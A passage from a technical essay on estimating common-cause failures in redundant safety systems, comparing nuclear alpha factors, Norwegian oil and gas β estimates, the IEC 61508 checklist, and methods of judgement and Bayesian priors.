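The yearly number of events fell by nine-tenths. If the decline is real, it is good for the plants but leaves fewer events to estimate from. The NRC uses a moving 15-year window, so the next update will drop the events of 2006 to 2010 and add those of 2021 to 2025. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to keep getting harder and think it may need a new method.

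Even the number of recorded events is uncertain. The table adds up to 405, while Wishart and colleagues give 434 for the same years. A separate NRC review found only 341 for a longer period, 1989 to 2021. The counts presumably follow different rules about what to include. One likely source of disagreement is setpoint drift, where an instrument still works but triggers at a value outside its permitted range. Wishart and colleagues report that such cases make up 53 of the 164 events recorded from 2006 to 2020, and they doubt that these are failures at all. The NRC leaves them out when it builds its priors, which limits their effect on the parameters, but they would still be counted if someone cited the total as evidence of how often common-cause failures occur.

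Outside the United States, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange, through which participating countries share coded event records. Pooling helps with rare events, but it also combines plants with different designs, test schedules and reporting habits, a problem that American data already have on a smaller scale. Stott and colleagues add that the American database does not record how often plants called on each component, so analysts have to estimate the number of demands from plant records. Alpha factors do not require this estimate because they are ratios of events, but the failure rates they multiply still depend on it.

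### Which components belong together

The choice of group can change a result as much as the alpha factors do. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a site with two reactors and five diesels of two makes. Its risk model placed these diesels in seven overlapping groups, including all five, the three of one make, the two of the other, and each reactor's own pair. The modellers used overlapping groups to avoid missing a shared cause, but a cause that disables one reactor's pair could then be counted several times, which overstates the risk. Under the new guidance, each reactor's model keeps one group, made up of that reactor's two diesels and the backup diesel that can supply either reactor.

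Under the new rule, analysts put redundant components in one group if they use the same failure rate for them, and usually in separate groups if they don't. Two diesels of different makes with pooled failure data get no credit for their differences. Analysts often treat a backup diesel with its own failure data as fully independent of the main ones, even if the same crew maintains them all. The NRC acknowledges that the first treatment may be too cautious and the second not cautious enough. A checklist with partial points for diversity at least allows for cases in between.

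A 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee shows why it is too optimistic to treat pumps with different drives as fully independent. Packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft, failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps that feed water to the steam generators. The different drives were meant to make it less likely that one cause would stop all the pumps, but the pumps had the same kind of seal. The NRC nevertheless advises against modelling such shared parts, because there is so little data that the uncertainty in the result would outweigh its usefulness. It asks analysts to treat the omission as a source of uncertainty instead.

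Some models also group diesels or water pumps across neighbouring reactors that can lend each other equipment. These models used alpha factors from groups within a single reactor. To check whether that was reasonable, the NRC searched its 341 events for similar failures that occurred close together in time at two units of one site, and found ten. (The handbook gives the share as 10%, but ten of 341 is 3%.) Until better estimates exist, analysts are to multiply the alpha factors for joint failures across reactors by 0.1. For a group of four diesels, this cuts the probability of losing all of them from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶.

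This correction is surely in the right direction, but its size is a rough guess. Some of the 341 events must have occurred at sites with one reactor, where a second unit could not have been affected. The search also could not find causes that disabled just one component at each reactor, because the database does not record either failure as a common-cause event. The ratio also varies between components. Strainers appear in six of the ten events, since seagrass or ice in the cooling water can reach both reactors at once. Of five recorded events in which debris bypassed the strainers, two affected two reactors. The NRC suggests a factor of 0.2 or more for cases like these.

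### Splitting the events by cause

Plant operators have long complained that alpha factors combine all causes. If a diesel generator fails because its room overheated, they argue, the NRC should not assess the event with a figure that also covers design errors and faulty repairs. The causal alpha factor method therefore sorts events into five cause groups (component, design, environment, human and other) and calculates a separate α for each. The ordinary alpha factor is the sum of these values, each weighted by its group's share of all failures.

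For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the ordinary α₂ is 1.07%. The causal values are 1.52% for design, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for the environment. The other two groups have values below the 1.07% average. This pattern is plausible because heat or debris can affect neighbouring pumps more easily than wear inside one pump can.

The weakness is in the cause labels. Wishart and colleagues, who work for the power industry's research institute EPRI and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, point out that the database allows only one cause per event. They repeat an example from the NRC's coding guide, in which a pump fails because of high humidity. The humidity came from a steam leak and reached the controls because a maintenance crew had not sealed the cabinet properly. Coders could label the failure as environment, component or human error, and the label determines which alpha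 factor it affects. They have not always chosen labels consistently. In one case they recorded a joint event as an installation error but both of the failures within it as the result of an inadequate procedure.

Some of the values for individual causes may reflect how hard the coders looked. Failures with an unknown cause include about 438 single failures and only two joint events. Investigators probably spend more time on joint failures and so find a cause for nearly all of them. This is more likely than unknown causes almost never affecting more than one component.

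Extreme environmental stress, such as a mass of debris at the water intake, has the opposite pattern, with 21 joint events and about 64 single failures. Its α₂ of 22% is ten times the generic prior mean. Wishart and colleagues would remove these events from the statistics because they result from an identifiable hazard. They would instead model them explicitly, as analysts already do for fires and earthquakes. That would avoid spreading the effect of a debris surge over accidents unrelated to debris, but it would require a model of each plant's surroundings.

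Dividing the data five ways also leaves very little in each part. Wishart and colleagues measure the resulting uncertainty with the error factor, the ratio of an estimate's 95th percentile to its median. About a quarter of the causal values have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000, so the data hardly constrain them.

The NRC generally advises against using causal alpha factors to grade events, except to test how sensitive a result is. Besides the problems with the labels, it notes that the values describe past failures, not what a given lapse might cause. A design flaw that would disable every pump but has rarely appeared in the records would hardly raise the value for design. Ma and colleagues also prefer the component-specific priors, although they helped develop both methods. Wishart and colleagues would remove any alpha factor with an error factor above 20 from the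 published tables, including alpha factors that do not depend on cause. If a risk model still needs a value, they suggest asking experts to estimate it.

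## How checklist values compare with field records

The oil and gas industry had no equivalent of the nuclear event databases. According to Hauge and colleagues, the β values in the data handbook for the PDS method came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear figures. They therefore went through maintenance records from six Norwegian installations and counted the common-cause failures. The β values they suggest for sensors, detectors and valves range from 11% to 20%, all above Annex D's maximum of 10%.

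### How the reviewers sorted the records

For each installation, SINTEF listed three to four years of maintenance notifications for the safety equipment in a spreadsheet. Its researchers then spent three to five days reviewing the list with the operator's specialists. They classified each notification as a safe failure, a dangerous failure that the system had detected, a dangerous undetected failure, or something that did not affect the safety function, such as missing fire insulation on a valve.

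Next they looked for dangerous undetected failures of similar equipment that had the same root cause and were discovered together. If a fault had disabled one device but could easily have disabled others, such as a valve wrongly adjusted during maintenance, they recorded it as a potential common-cause failure. These potential cases helped them rank the causes but did not count towards β.

Crews did not record many of the multiple failures as common-cause failures, even when the same fault appeared in successive tests. An operator who relies on such records will conclude that common-cause failures are rare.

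### Results by equipment group

The table leaves out deluge valves because they had too few failures for an estimate. Its three middle columns give alternative estimates of β, as percentages, from the same records.

| Equipment | Undetected failures | Common-cause events | Failures in those events | β, all failures | β, two per event | β, PDS estimator | Suggested β | 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
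| Shutdown valves | 279 | 12 | 68 | 24% | 10% | 16% | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 4 | 17 | 23% | 13% | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 6 | 23 | 52% | 36% | 37% | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 11 | 32 | 22% | 16% | 11% | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 5 | 20 | 27% | 16% | 16% | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 8 | 19 | 29% | 26% | 15% | 15% | 7% |
| Level transmitters | 54 | 3 | 13 | 24% | 13% | 18% | 15% | 6% |
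| Pressure transmitters | 44 | 4 | 13 | 30% | 21% | 19% | 15% | 6% |
| Temperature and flow transmitters | 14 | 2 | 6 | 43% | 33% | 33% | 15% | 6% |

About a quarter of the undetected failures were part of common-cause events, and the suggested β values are two to four times those in the handbook. The pressure transmitters had 44 undetected failures in 32 million hours, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. For a 1oo2 pair with that failure rate, tested yearly, raising β from 6% to 15% increases the PFD from 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.3 × 10⁻⁴. The pair still meets SIL 3, but leaves almost none of the SIL 3 allowance for the logic unit and the valves.

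The suggested values also rest partly on judgement. Hauge and colleagues gave most weight to the PDS estimator and then adjusted the results, always downwards. They cut the value for fire dampers from 37% to 20% because the estimate seemed too high to use. For temperature and flow transmitters, which had only 14 failures between them, they used the figure for the other transmitters.

The reviews also cast doubt on the common simplification of ignoring failures that a self-test reveals. Crews usually repaired these failures within a few days, but some stayed unrepaired for several weeks. IEC's tables assume a repair time of 8 hours, and three weeks is 63 times as long.

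### Why the three estimates differ

For the level transmitters, the 24% counts every failure in a common-cause event, and the 13% counts each event as a pair. The PDS estimator is the average share of a failed transmitter's neighbours that failed with it. If the transmitters sit in groups of nine, that share is zero for the 41 single failures, one for the nine that failed together, and one in eight for the four in the smaller events. The average over all 54 is

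(41 × 0 + 9 × 1 + 4 × 1/8)/54 = 9.5/54 ≈ 18%.

All three estimators agree when the devices are in pairs and every common-cause event disables both. They diverge when events are larger. Three of the shutdown valve events disabled 19, 11 and 10 valves, so counting each as a failure of only two valves lowers β from 24% to 10%. Most of the events among pressure safety valves were small, and for these valves the PDS estimator gives the lowest value because it assumes groups of six and counts a double failure as leaving the other four valves working.

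The β for shutdown valves also depends on the assumed group size, which is taken from the largest event. A group size of 19 for every valve gives a β of 13%. Treating the valves on the pipeline risers, where the event involving ten valves occurred, as separate groups of ten gives 17%. The published figure is 16%.

A single event can also dominate the estimate. The nine level transmitters failed because their measuring principle did not suit the application. Without that event, all three estimators would give 4/45, or 9%, since the largest remaining event would set the group size at two. One poor choice of instrument therefore accounts for about half of the PDS estimate. It is a common cause, but three events are too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen. If common-cause events occur at random, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of between about 0.6 and 9 events.

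### Events that could have gone either way

Several of the larger totals depend on how the reviewers classified a single event. Ten of the 17 blowdown valve failures in common-cause events came from the same leak in the pneumatic tubing, which left too little air pressure to open the valves. The leak resembles the case of the overhauled hydraulic unit, which Hauge and colleagues would ideally model as shared equipment. Without those ten failures, the all-failures estimate for blowdown valves drops from 23% to 11%.

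Another decision, by contrast, lowered the all-failures estimate for fire detectors. On one installation, 34 flame detectors of an old type failed without raising an alarm, and the operator replaced the whole set. The researchers left these failures out, although they acknowledge that they could have treated them as a common-cause failure due to poor design. Including them would have raised the estimate from 29% to 54%.

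In seven of the 11 events among pressure safety valves, neighbouring valves failed together for no recorded reason. Coincidence could explain perhaps one of these seven, assuming the recorded failure rate, one neighbour for every valve and a test once a year. The testing method is a bigger concern, because staff at some installations listened for the valve to open and recorded a failure if they could not confirm it. Noise around a vessel could therefore make two working valves look like a common-cause failure.

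The count also includes joint failures of valves that are not redundant partners, which could bias β either way. Counting joint failures with any other valve in the installation overstates the risk to a particular partner. But two sensors on one vessel have more in common than two valves in different systems, so they may be more likely to fail together.

More than half of the undetected failures of the shutdown valves, excluding riser valves, were cases where the valve closed too slowly. The largest event was of this kind, with 19 valves affected by badly designed hydraulic connections. A PFD calculation treats these valves as if they had never moved, although a valve that closes too slowly to meet its requirement would still help in many emergencies.

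The study has no estimate for logic units because none of the installations tagged the relevant components separately, so it can't test Annex D's lower range for logic. Crews also often recorded faults in input and output cards as transmitter or valve failures, so some failures in the table may have occurred in the logic units.

These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they don't justify a value of 5%. Even the lowest of the three estimates is at least 10% for every equipment group, and the researchers left potential common-cause failures out of all three.

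### Differences between installations

The estimated β for shutdown valves ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. At one site, every undetected fire damper failure was part of a common-cause event, while other sites had no such events for some kinds of equipment.

Small numbers would produce some of this spread. Shutdown valves had 12 events across six installations, which averaged 46 undetected failures each. At an average site, the event with 19 valves would by itself give a β of 41%. But the causes were also local. Hauge and colleagues generally did not see identical events at different installations, which they attribute partly to particular designs, operating practices and surroundings. Most plants may therefore have a β well below the average, with a few far above it, and an engineer designing a new plant can't know which kind it will be.

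Their remedy is a checklist for each main type of valve and detector, with weights based on the recorded causes. For shutdown valves, the questions on design carry 45% of the weight, those on operation and maintenance 35% and those on the environment 20%. The analyst multiplies the weight of each question by a factor for the plant's defences:

- 3 if there is no defence;
- 1 if the defence is of average standard for the industry;
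- 0.5 if it is better than average but has a limited or unproven effect;
- 0.1 if the plant has documented a strong effect.

The generic β is multiplied by the sum of these products. In the worked example the sum is 0.79, so a β of 12% becomes 9.5%. If every question applies, the result can range from 1.2% to 36%. Reaching 2% would require documented strong effects on questions carrying about five-sixths of the weight, and better-than-average defences on the rest.

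These weights can be traced to failures, unlike the points in Annex D, but only loosely, because the researchers divided the causes among the three categories by a subjective weighting. They adapted the four factors from a nuclear scale for grading potential common-cause failures, so nobody has measured whether a missing defence triples the risk.

### The customary 2 to 5%

Stephen Thomas, a functional safety engineer and member of the IEC 61508 committee, confirms in *Typical Common Cause?* that, in his experience, engineers usually set β between 2% and 5%. He thinks SINTEF's figures will surprise colleagues who enter 2% in their software by habit, and he traces the habit to Annex D.

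He argues that engineers complete the checklist during design, so it does not reflect how people later build, run and maintain the system. This is a fair point about timing, although the checklist does ask about maintenance procedures and training. He also argues that companies with poor safety practices probably overrate their own operation and maintenance. They would then get a low β and build a less robust system, when they need a more robust one.

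For comparison, Thomas cites NASA guidance that suggests a β of 10% when no other data are available, and a Space Shuttle study that estimated 13%. He also cites a generic nuclear prior that puts β below 5.2% with 70% confidence and below 18.1% with 95% confidence. He finds the upper figure alarming, but the prior gives some support to the custom, because it implies that a component in a typical nuclear plant is more likely than not to have a β of 5% or less.

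IEC defends low values by arguing that its other requirements should already have removed many systematic failures. The Norwegian records weaken this argument. Apart from the pressure safety valves, most of the equipment had a SIL classification, so its owners had presumably applied those requirements, yet β was still 10% or more. A stronger defence is that a well-run plant could resemble the Norwegian installation where β for shutdown valves was 5%. An operator who claims this should have test records to support it.

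Some engineers replied to Thomas that β is inherently uncertain. He agrees, but does not accept this as a reason to avoid estimating it. Any redundant system in service has some rate of common-cause failure, whether or not anyone has tried to estimate it.

SINTEF has published newer values than the 2013 ones in the table. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) updates the handbook's β values and draws on much more operating experience. It also gives separate failure rates for several kinds of sensor and valve, according to properties such as size and measuring principle. A new calculation with the PDS method should start from that edition.

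### Causes of failure on railways

*Evaluation of IEC 61508 Defenses for Common Cause Failures in Railway Industry* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos Ardila and Punnekkat, 2025) compared the checklist's weights with the train manufacturer Alstom's historical reports of problems during validation, installation, testing or operation. The researchers selected 30 common-cause events and sorted both their root causes and the checklist's points into design, operation and environment.

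The table gives their results, as Govardhan Rao summarises them in her thesis, and the range of shares that Hauge and colleagues assigned to different kinds of Norwegian equipment.

| | Design | Operation | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the IEC 61508 checklist | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| 30 railway events | 33% | 63% | 3% |
| Norwegian oil and gas equipment | 25–50% | 25–40% | 15–35% |

Operation accounts for 19 of the 30 railway events. Even allowing for the small sample, its share is very probably above 40%, twice its weight in the checklist. The Norwegian shares are lower but still exceed 20% for every kind of equipment. The records of the two industries differ, but both suggest that the checklist gives operation too little weight.

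The railway categories are broad, however. "Operation" includes five events that Alstom attributed to documentation without enough detail, two to inefficient self-inspection and one to a manufacturing workforce issue. Only two of the 19 events have labels that begin with "maintenance". Another manufacturing problem is listed under design. The researchers also selected events more broadly than the usual definition of a common-cause failure allows, accepting separate events with a shared root cause as well as joint failures.

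More fundamentally, the causes of recorded failures don't directly show how much each defence is worth. Alstom has used the IEC 61508 method for years. If its design measures work well, they will have prevented many design-related failures that would otherwise appear in the reports. A low number of such failures would then be a sign that the measures deserve their points. To set the weights properly, researchers would need to compare systems with and without a given defence, which neither study does.

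The comparison shows a weakness in how the checklist adds its points. Govardhan Rao notes that a system with no defences against operational causes can still get a β of 1% for logic and 2% for sensors. It loses 20 points, and the remaining 80 are enough for the lowest β available for hidden failures. This is hard to reconcile with her view that the checklist is often conservative, because overlooking the main cause of joint failures would make β too low. The 30 events aren't enough to determine whether the checklist's β values are too high or too low, since calculating β also requires a count of the failures that affected only one component.

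## Whether the numbers are measurement or judgment

A measured β changes when the failure record changes, but a checklist β does not. Two pressure sensors with 49 points get a β of 5%, whether such pairs have failed together twice or twenty times. Since IEC had no data with which to calibrate the points, the case for a checklist value has to rest on argument, and the argument needs five premises:

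1. Common failures rise and fall in proportion to all of a component's failures.
2. The measures on the list lower the shared fraction of failures.
3. Their effects add up, with the stated weights.
4. The values carry over from one plant to another.
5. Different assessors give the same system the same score.

An alpha factor calculated from counts of recorded events doesn't depend on points or weights. But it still has to apply to the plant that uses it, and different coders have to interpret the same event report in the same way.

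### Redundancy as proof

In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of aviation regulation, Downer (2009) accepts redundancy as engineering but objects to its use as proof of reliability. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires a safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. An engineer can instead calculate the required figure by multiplying the modest failure probabilities of two redundant channels, provided that the failures are independent. But testing the two channels together to find out how independent they are would also take too long, which is the problem the multiplication was supposed to avoid.

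Downer opens with a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. Volcanic ash had clogged them, and they restarted only after the aircraft had descended below the ash cloud. Nobody had thought of ash as a cause, and the industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

The case also shows that even a guessed β can be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that each engine fails on one flight in 10,000. The product rule gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ per flight for losing all four. Fleming's model with a β of only 1% gives 10⁻⁶, which is ten billion times higher, and it doesn't require anyone to have thought of ash. The 1% would have been a guess, but a far better one than the β of zero implied by the product rule.

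The limit on testing is also less severe for industrial sensors than for airliners. For the pair in the earlier calculations, a β of 5% means shared failures at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. About 6,800 pair-years without a joint failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher. No single plant has that much experience, but an industry with 680 such pairs collects it in ten years. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2016) himself distinguishes jetliners, whose reliability he thinks people can know, from reactors. One difference is that thousands of similar jetliners are in service.

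Downer also objects that redundancy can add hazards. In his example, an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The probability of disaster is 2.8% per flight with two engines but 3.9% with four, because there are more engines to explode. A β can't represent this, because even at its maximum of 100% a redundant pair is calculated to be no worse than a single channel. An analyst therefore has to model separately any failures that damage other equipment.

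### Better components and shared causes

IEC calls the justification for the first premise "tenuous". To see how much depends on that premise, suppose an engineer takes a β of 5% from records of sensors that fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour and applies it to a new make that fails a third as often. The table gives the PFD of a pair tested yearly, under three assumptions about the shared failures.

| Shared failures | PFD of the new pair | SIL band |
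|---|---|---|
| Fall in proportion to the failure rate | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
| Fall with its square root | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Do not fall at all | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

The truth is probably between the first row and the last. The SIL 4 result therefore holds only if the premise is almost exactly right. For a sensor that fails about as often as those in the records, all three assumptions give the same answer.

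The American event records could test this premise. Common-cause events in reactors fell by nine-tenths in about two decades. If the premise holds, single failures of the same components should have fallen by about as much.

### One measure, counted twice

Measures that act on root causes prevent single failures as well as joint ones, so they can reduce common failures without lowering β.

Environmental testing, for example, was worth 20 points on the checklist, which lowered β from 10% to 5% for the identical sensors. Suppose an untested sensor has 100 failures over a long period and shares 10 of them with its partner. If hardening it against heat and humidity halves both its shared and unshared failures, 50 remain, of which 5 are shared, and β is still 10%. An engineer who combines the lower failure rate with the checklist's β of 5% calculates 2.5 shared failures, half the true number.

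The checklist could still be right about these tests. Heat reaches every channel in a room, so hardening may well remove a larger share of the shared failures than of the single ones. But the size of the reduction in beta depends on how much larger that share is, and the 20 points are not based on any figure for this.

The premise is stronger for measures that weaken only the coupling. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 whose engines failed because the same personnel had serviced all three and left the O-rings out of the oil lines on each. Having different crews service the engines would probably have prevented the joint failure, and it would hardly affect how often a single engine fails. He also reports experiments in which channels of different design were safer together than identical ones, though less safe than independent ones would have been. These experiments confirm the direction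 of the effect for diversity, but a checklist also requires an estimate of its size.

### Adding up overlapping defences

The scoring schemes combine defences differently. Annex D and Humphreys' scheme add scores, each on its own scale, while the partial beta factor method multiplies them. They can't all be right, and there are good reasons to think it is wrong to give each defence a fixed number of points when two defences protect against the same cause.

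Suppose a type of sensor pair has 100 joint failures over many years, 60 from heat and 40 from bad calibration. Cooling the cabinets would prevent 80% of the heat failures, moving the sensors apart would prevent half of them, and using different technicians would prevent half of the calibration failures. In a plant without cooling, moving the sensors apart prevents 30 joint failures. In a plant with cooling, only 12 heat failures are left, so moving the sensors apart prevents 6. Using different technicians prevents 20 in either plant. Separation therefore prevents more failures than different technicians do in the plant without cooling, but fewer in the plant with it, so no single set of points can rank the two measures correctly for both plants.

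Researchers might be able to use field data to check the weights of two or three of the most important measures, but hardly those of the whole checklist. A study testing whether one measure halves β from 5% to 2.5% would need roughly 1,750 failure events from pairs with the measure, and as many from pairs without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Norwegian review of six installations had about 800 dangerous undetected failures in total, across all kinds of equipment, and the 2010 checklist has 37 questions.

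### From one plant to another

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) tells analysts to use records from the whole industry, because any one plant has too few common-cause events for a reliable estimate. A review of American operating experience from 1972 to 1981 had classified 2,654 events and found 113 common-cause events among them. Under the guide, analysts must first judge whether each event could have happened in their plant and what effect it would have had there.

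*Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), a German contribution to a European comparison of methods, warns of two kinds of error that analysts can make when they apply data to a system with a different degree of redundancy. It reports that both lead to extremely pessimistic results. A checklist is more likely to be too optimistic, because β at the Norwegian plants exceeded the top of the checklist's range.

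Countries also differ in what they count. *General Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Johanson, Rasmuson and colleagues, 2004) calls the differences between national criteria "a serious obstacle" to using another country's data. Counts from that exchange, reported in *Dependency Analysis Guidance* (Becker, Jänkälä and colleagues, 2007), show the size of the problem. The table converts them into common-cause events per 100 group-years, where one group-year is one redundant group observed for a year. The conversion assumes that each country observed all of its groups throughout its recording period.

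| Equipment | Finland | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 11 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Safety and relief valves | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Control rod drives | 12 | 0.2 | 12 |

For the first three kinds of equipment, the countries' event frequencies differ by at most a factor of 2.4, which is encouraging given how few events there are. For control rod drives, they differ by a factor of about 50. At the Swedish rate, the German groups would have had about 48 events, but they had one. The German records divide the drives into 59 groups and the Finnish records into two, so part of the difference probably comes from how analysts grouped the drives. Such differences also affect any β estimated from these kinds of records, although the figures here are frequencies, not values of β.

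The Norwegian estimates of β for shutdown valves ranged from 5% to 40% within a single industry. An average from six installations is a fair starting point for estimating β at a seventh, but the seventh's actual β could easily differ from that average by a factor of two or three.

### Ten teams and one feedwater system

In the mid-1980s, the European Community's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy ran an exercise to test how far analysts agree. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), the organisers wanted to assess the uncertainties in common-cause analysis and eventually agree on procedures. The exercise was the second of four. The others dealt with systems reliability, human reliability and sequences of events in an accident. Poucet (1991) reviews all four in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*.

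Ten teams from eight countries analysed the same system, the emergency feedwater supply of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the organisers fixed the system's boundaries, the success criteria, and the analysis and data for independent failures. Each team then added common-cause failures with whatever methods and data it thought appropriate. Each team also assessed the same set of American event reports on its own. Because everything else was held constant, differences between the results should come from how the teams treated common causes.

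The Commission describes where the teams disagreed but gives no figure for the spread between them. Most of the variation that analysts introduced arose in the qualitative phase, when they decided which components could fail together and from what causes. The largest uncertainties lay in collecting and interpreting data. Once teams agreed on the qualitative analysis and read the data consistently, the choice between established parametric models, such as the beta factor and its relatives, made little difference. The American team used a draft of the Commission's own guide, so the Commission was a participant with a method to promote, but its main finding does not favor any particular formula.

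Twenty years later, Becker and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that does include figures. They used three methods, one each from Germany, Finland and Sweden, to estimate common-cause failure rates for emergency diesels and centrifugal pumps in groups of four. At first each team interpreted the events itself. The teams disagreed mainly about which events to include, for example whether pumps in service systems belonged in the data. Depending on the interpretation, the diesel records contained 4 to 9 failures of two diesels, 0.2 to 0.6 of three, and 0.2 to 0.6 of all four.

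The teams then used an agreed set of data, but some of the disagreement remained. The Finnish method, for instance, gives two failures half weight if they occurred one to two test intervals apart, while the German method does not weight failures by timing. The German method also assumes that the number of components disabled by a shared shock follows a binomial distribution. It tended to give higher rates for the loss of all four diesels and lower rates for the loss of two. Becker and colleagues observe that the binomial assumption pushes estimates away from values that the records support better.

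Both comparisons concern analysts who work from events, so they don't test whether two engineers would score one plant alike on the Annex D checklist. The checklist's questions are narrower, which should help, but some of the words can be read more or less strictly. Downer describes a similar problem in the certification of the Boeing 747-400. American and European regulators had identically worded rules on the segregation of redundant wiring, but the Europeans read "segregation" more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process. As a result, two versions of the aircraft now exist. Two assessors could disagree in the same way over a question about separate cable routes.

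Because the final table has only four rows, it hides most small disagreements between assessors and magnifies the rest. Suppose that two assessors' scores differ by 5 points and that the lower score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 70. In four cases out of five, both assessors get a β of 5%. In the fifth case, one gets 5% and the other gets 2%.

### Collecting points

Incentives only push scores up, whereas honest disagreement raises them about as often as it lowers them. The engineer who fills in the checklist often works for a project that has to reach a target SIL, and can see from the table exactly how many points are missing. Once a project has reached a β of 2% by adding one sentence to its maintenance manual, as the logic system in the 1997 example could, the calculation gives it no reason to spend money on a diverse channel.

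Points of this kind are also easiest to earn where a document is enough. It is much easier for a reviewer to confirm that a written procedure exists than to confirm that a night shift follows it. Thomas's worry about companies overrating their own maintenance therefore applies most to these points.

Somebody with access to the scores of a few hundred projects could test this charge by plotting the scores, without any failure data. The scores would cluster just above 45 and 70 if projects stop collecting points once they have enough, whereas the distribution should be smooth around those values if the scores reflect only the state of the plants. An independent assessor would reduce the problem, as would a sliding scale on which the last point is worth no more than the one before.

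### What a rough value is worth

The strongest point in favour of β is that leaving it out makes the calculated PFD too low. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some early nuclear risk assessments did not model common-cause failures, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. The table compares the true PFD of the sensor pair with the PFD calculated if the engineer assumes a β of zero or 5%.

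| True β | True PFD | True PFD divided by the result for β = 0 | True PFD divided by the result for β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 | 1.9 |
| 15% | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 26 | 2.8 |

Guessing a β of 5% gives a result that is off by less than a factor of three in either direction over the whole range, whereas leaving β out underestimates the risk by a factor of 4 to 26. None of the objections to the checklist comes close to justifying a β of zero.

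The lowest values in the checklist serve a similar purpose. The 1997 draft's minimum of 2% for hidden sensor failures stops extra channels from bringing the calculated PFD of a group below a fiftieth of a single sensor's. Nobody measured the 2%, but it limits what people may claim, and such a limit only has to be prudent. This answers a good part of Downer's complaint, since he attacks calculations that assume independence and multiply probabilities with no lower limit on the result.

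Defenders also argue that a checklist makes designers think of defences they would otherwise have missed. This is plausible, and the Ispra exercise lends it some support, because the Commission concluded that a numerical result means little without a thorough qualitative analysis first. But the benefit comes from the questions, so a designer who answered all 37 and discarded the score would benefit just as much, as would one who carried out the compulsory analysis in the draft third edition.

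### Judgment that can fail a test

A number based on judgment can be reliable if the people who made it have a good record. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2007) reviews 45 expert panels that used the classical model, a method developed at Delft University of Technology. Analysts ask each expert for ranges, not single values, and include some questions from the same field whose answers the analysts already know. If an expert is 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Experts who do well on these test questions, with ranges narrow enough to be useful, get more weight on the questions whose answers are unknown.

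The committee behind Annex D could have done this, at least in later editions, by asking its members to predict β for several kinds of equipment whose records were about to be reviewed, then weighting their opinions on the checklist by how accurate their predictions were. The Norwegian handbook provides an informal trial. Its older values were too low for all nine equipment groups when SINTEF reviewed the records. If errors were independent and as likely to be high as low, nine low values out of nine would be very unlikely, but most of the values probably came from the same experts and sources. Because the handbook gave no ranges, nobody can tell whether its experts were overconfident or knew they were guessing.

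Structured judgment still has a weakness here. Questions with known answers tend to concern equipment with good records, and experts who answer them correctly may not be as accurate about a new design that has no records.

### A range of priors

When there are only a few events, analysts combine them with a prior, and the choice of prior is itself a judgment. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, propose using a set of priors and reporting the range of results.

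For an alpha factor, the standard calculation is

estimate = (n + s·t)/(N + s),

where N is the number of failure events on record, n is the number of those that involved exactly k components, t is the value the analyst expected beforehand, and s is the weight of that expectation, measured in imaginary events. Their example has a group of four components with 36 events, of which 35 were single failures and one was double. If the analyst expects all four to fail together in 0.5% of events and gives this a weight of 10, the estimate is 0.05/46, or 0.11%. If the analyst instead starts from one imaginary event for each possible outcome, it is 1/40, or 2.5%. The same record therefore gives two answers that differ by a factor of 23, and Troffaes and colleagues find this degree of variation "somewhat alarming".

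In their approach, the analyst states a lower and an upper bound for t and for s. They consider weights from 1 to 10 reasonable for alpha factors. (The NRC's generic prior for pairs, with its 22.9 imaginary events, has more than twice the weight at the top of that range.)

In this example, crews test both sensors in a pair at the same time, and 40 failure events are on record. The analyst thinks a sensible person could have expected anything from 1% to 10% of events to be double failures before seeing the record, and allows that expectation a weight from 1 to 10. If one event was double, the estimate of α₂ ranges from (1 + 10 × 0.01)/50 = 2.2% to (1 + 10 × 0.10)/50 = 4.0%. If no event was double, it ranges from (1 × 0.01)/41 = 0.02% to (10 × 0.10)/50 = 2.0%. The last two columns convert these estimates into β and the PFD of the usual pair.

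| Double failures among 40 events | α₂ | β | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
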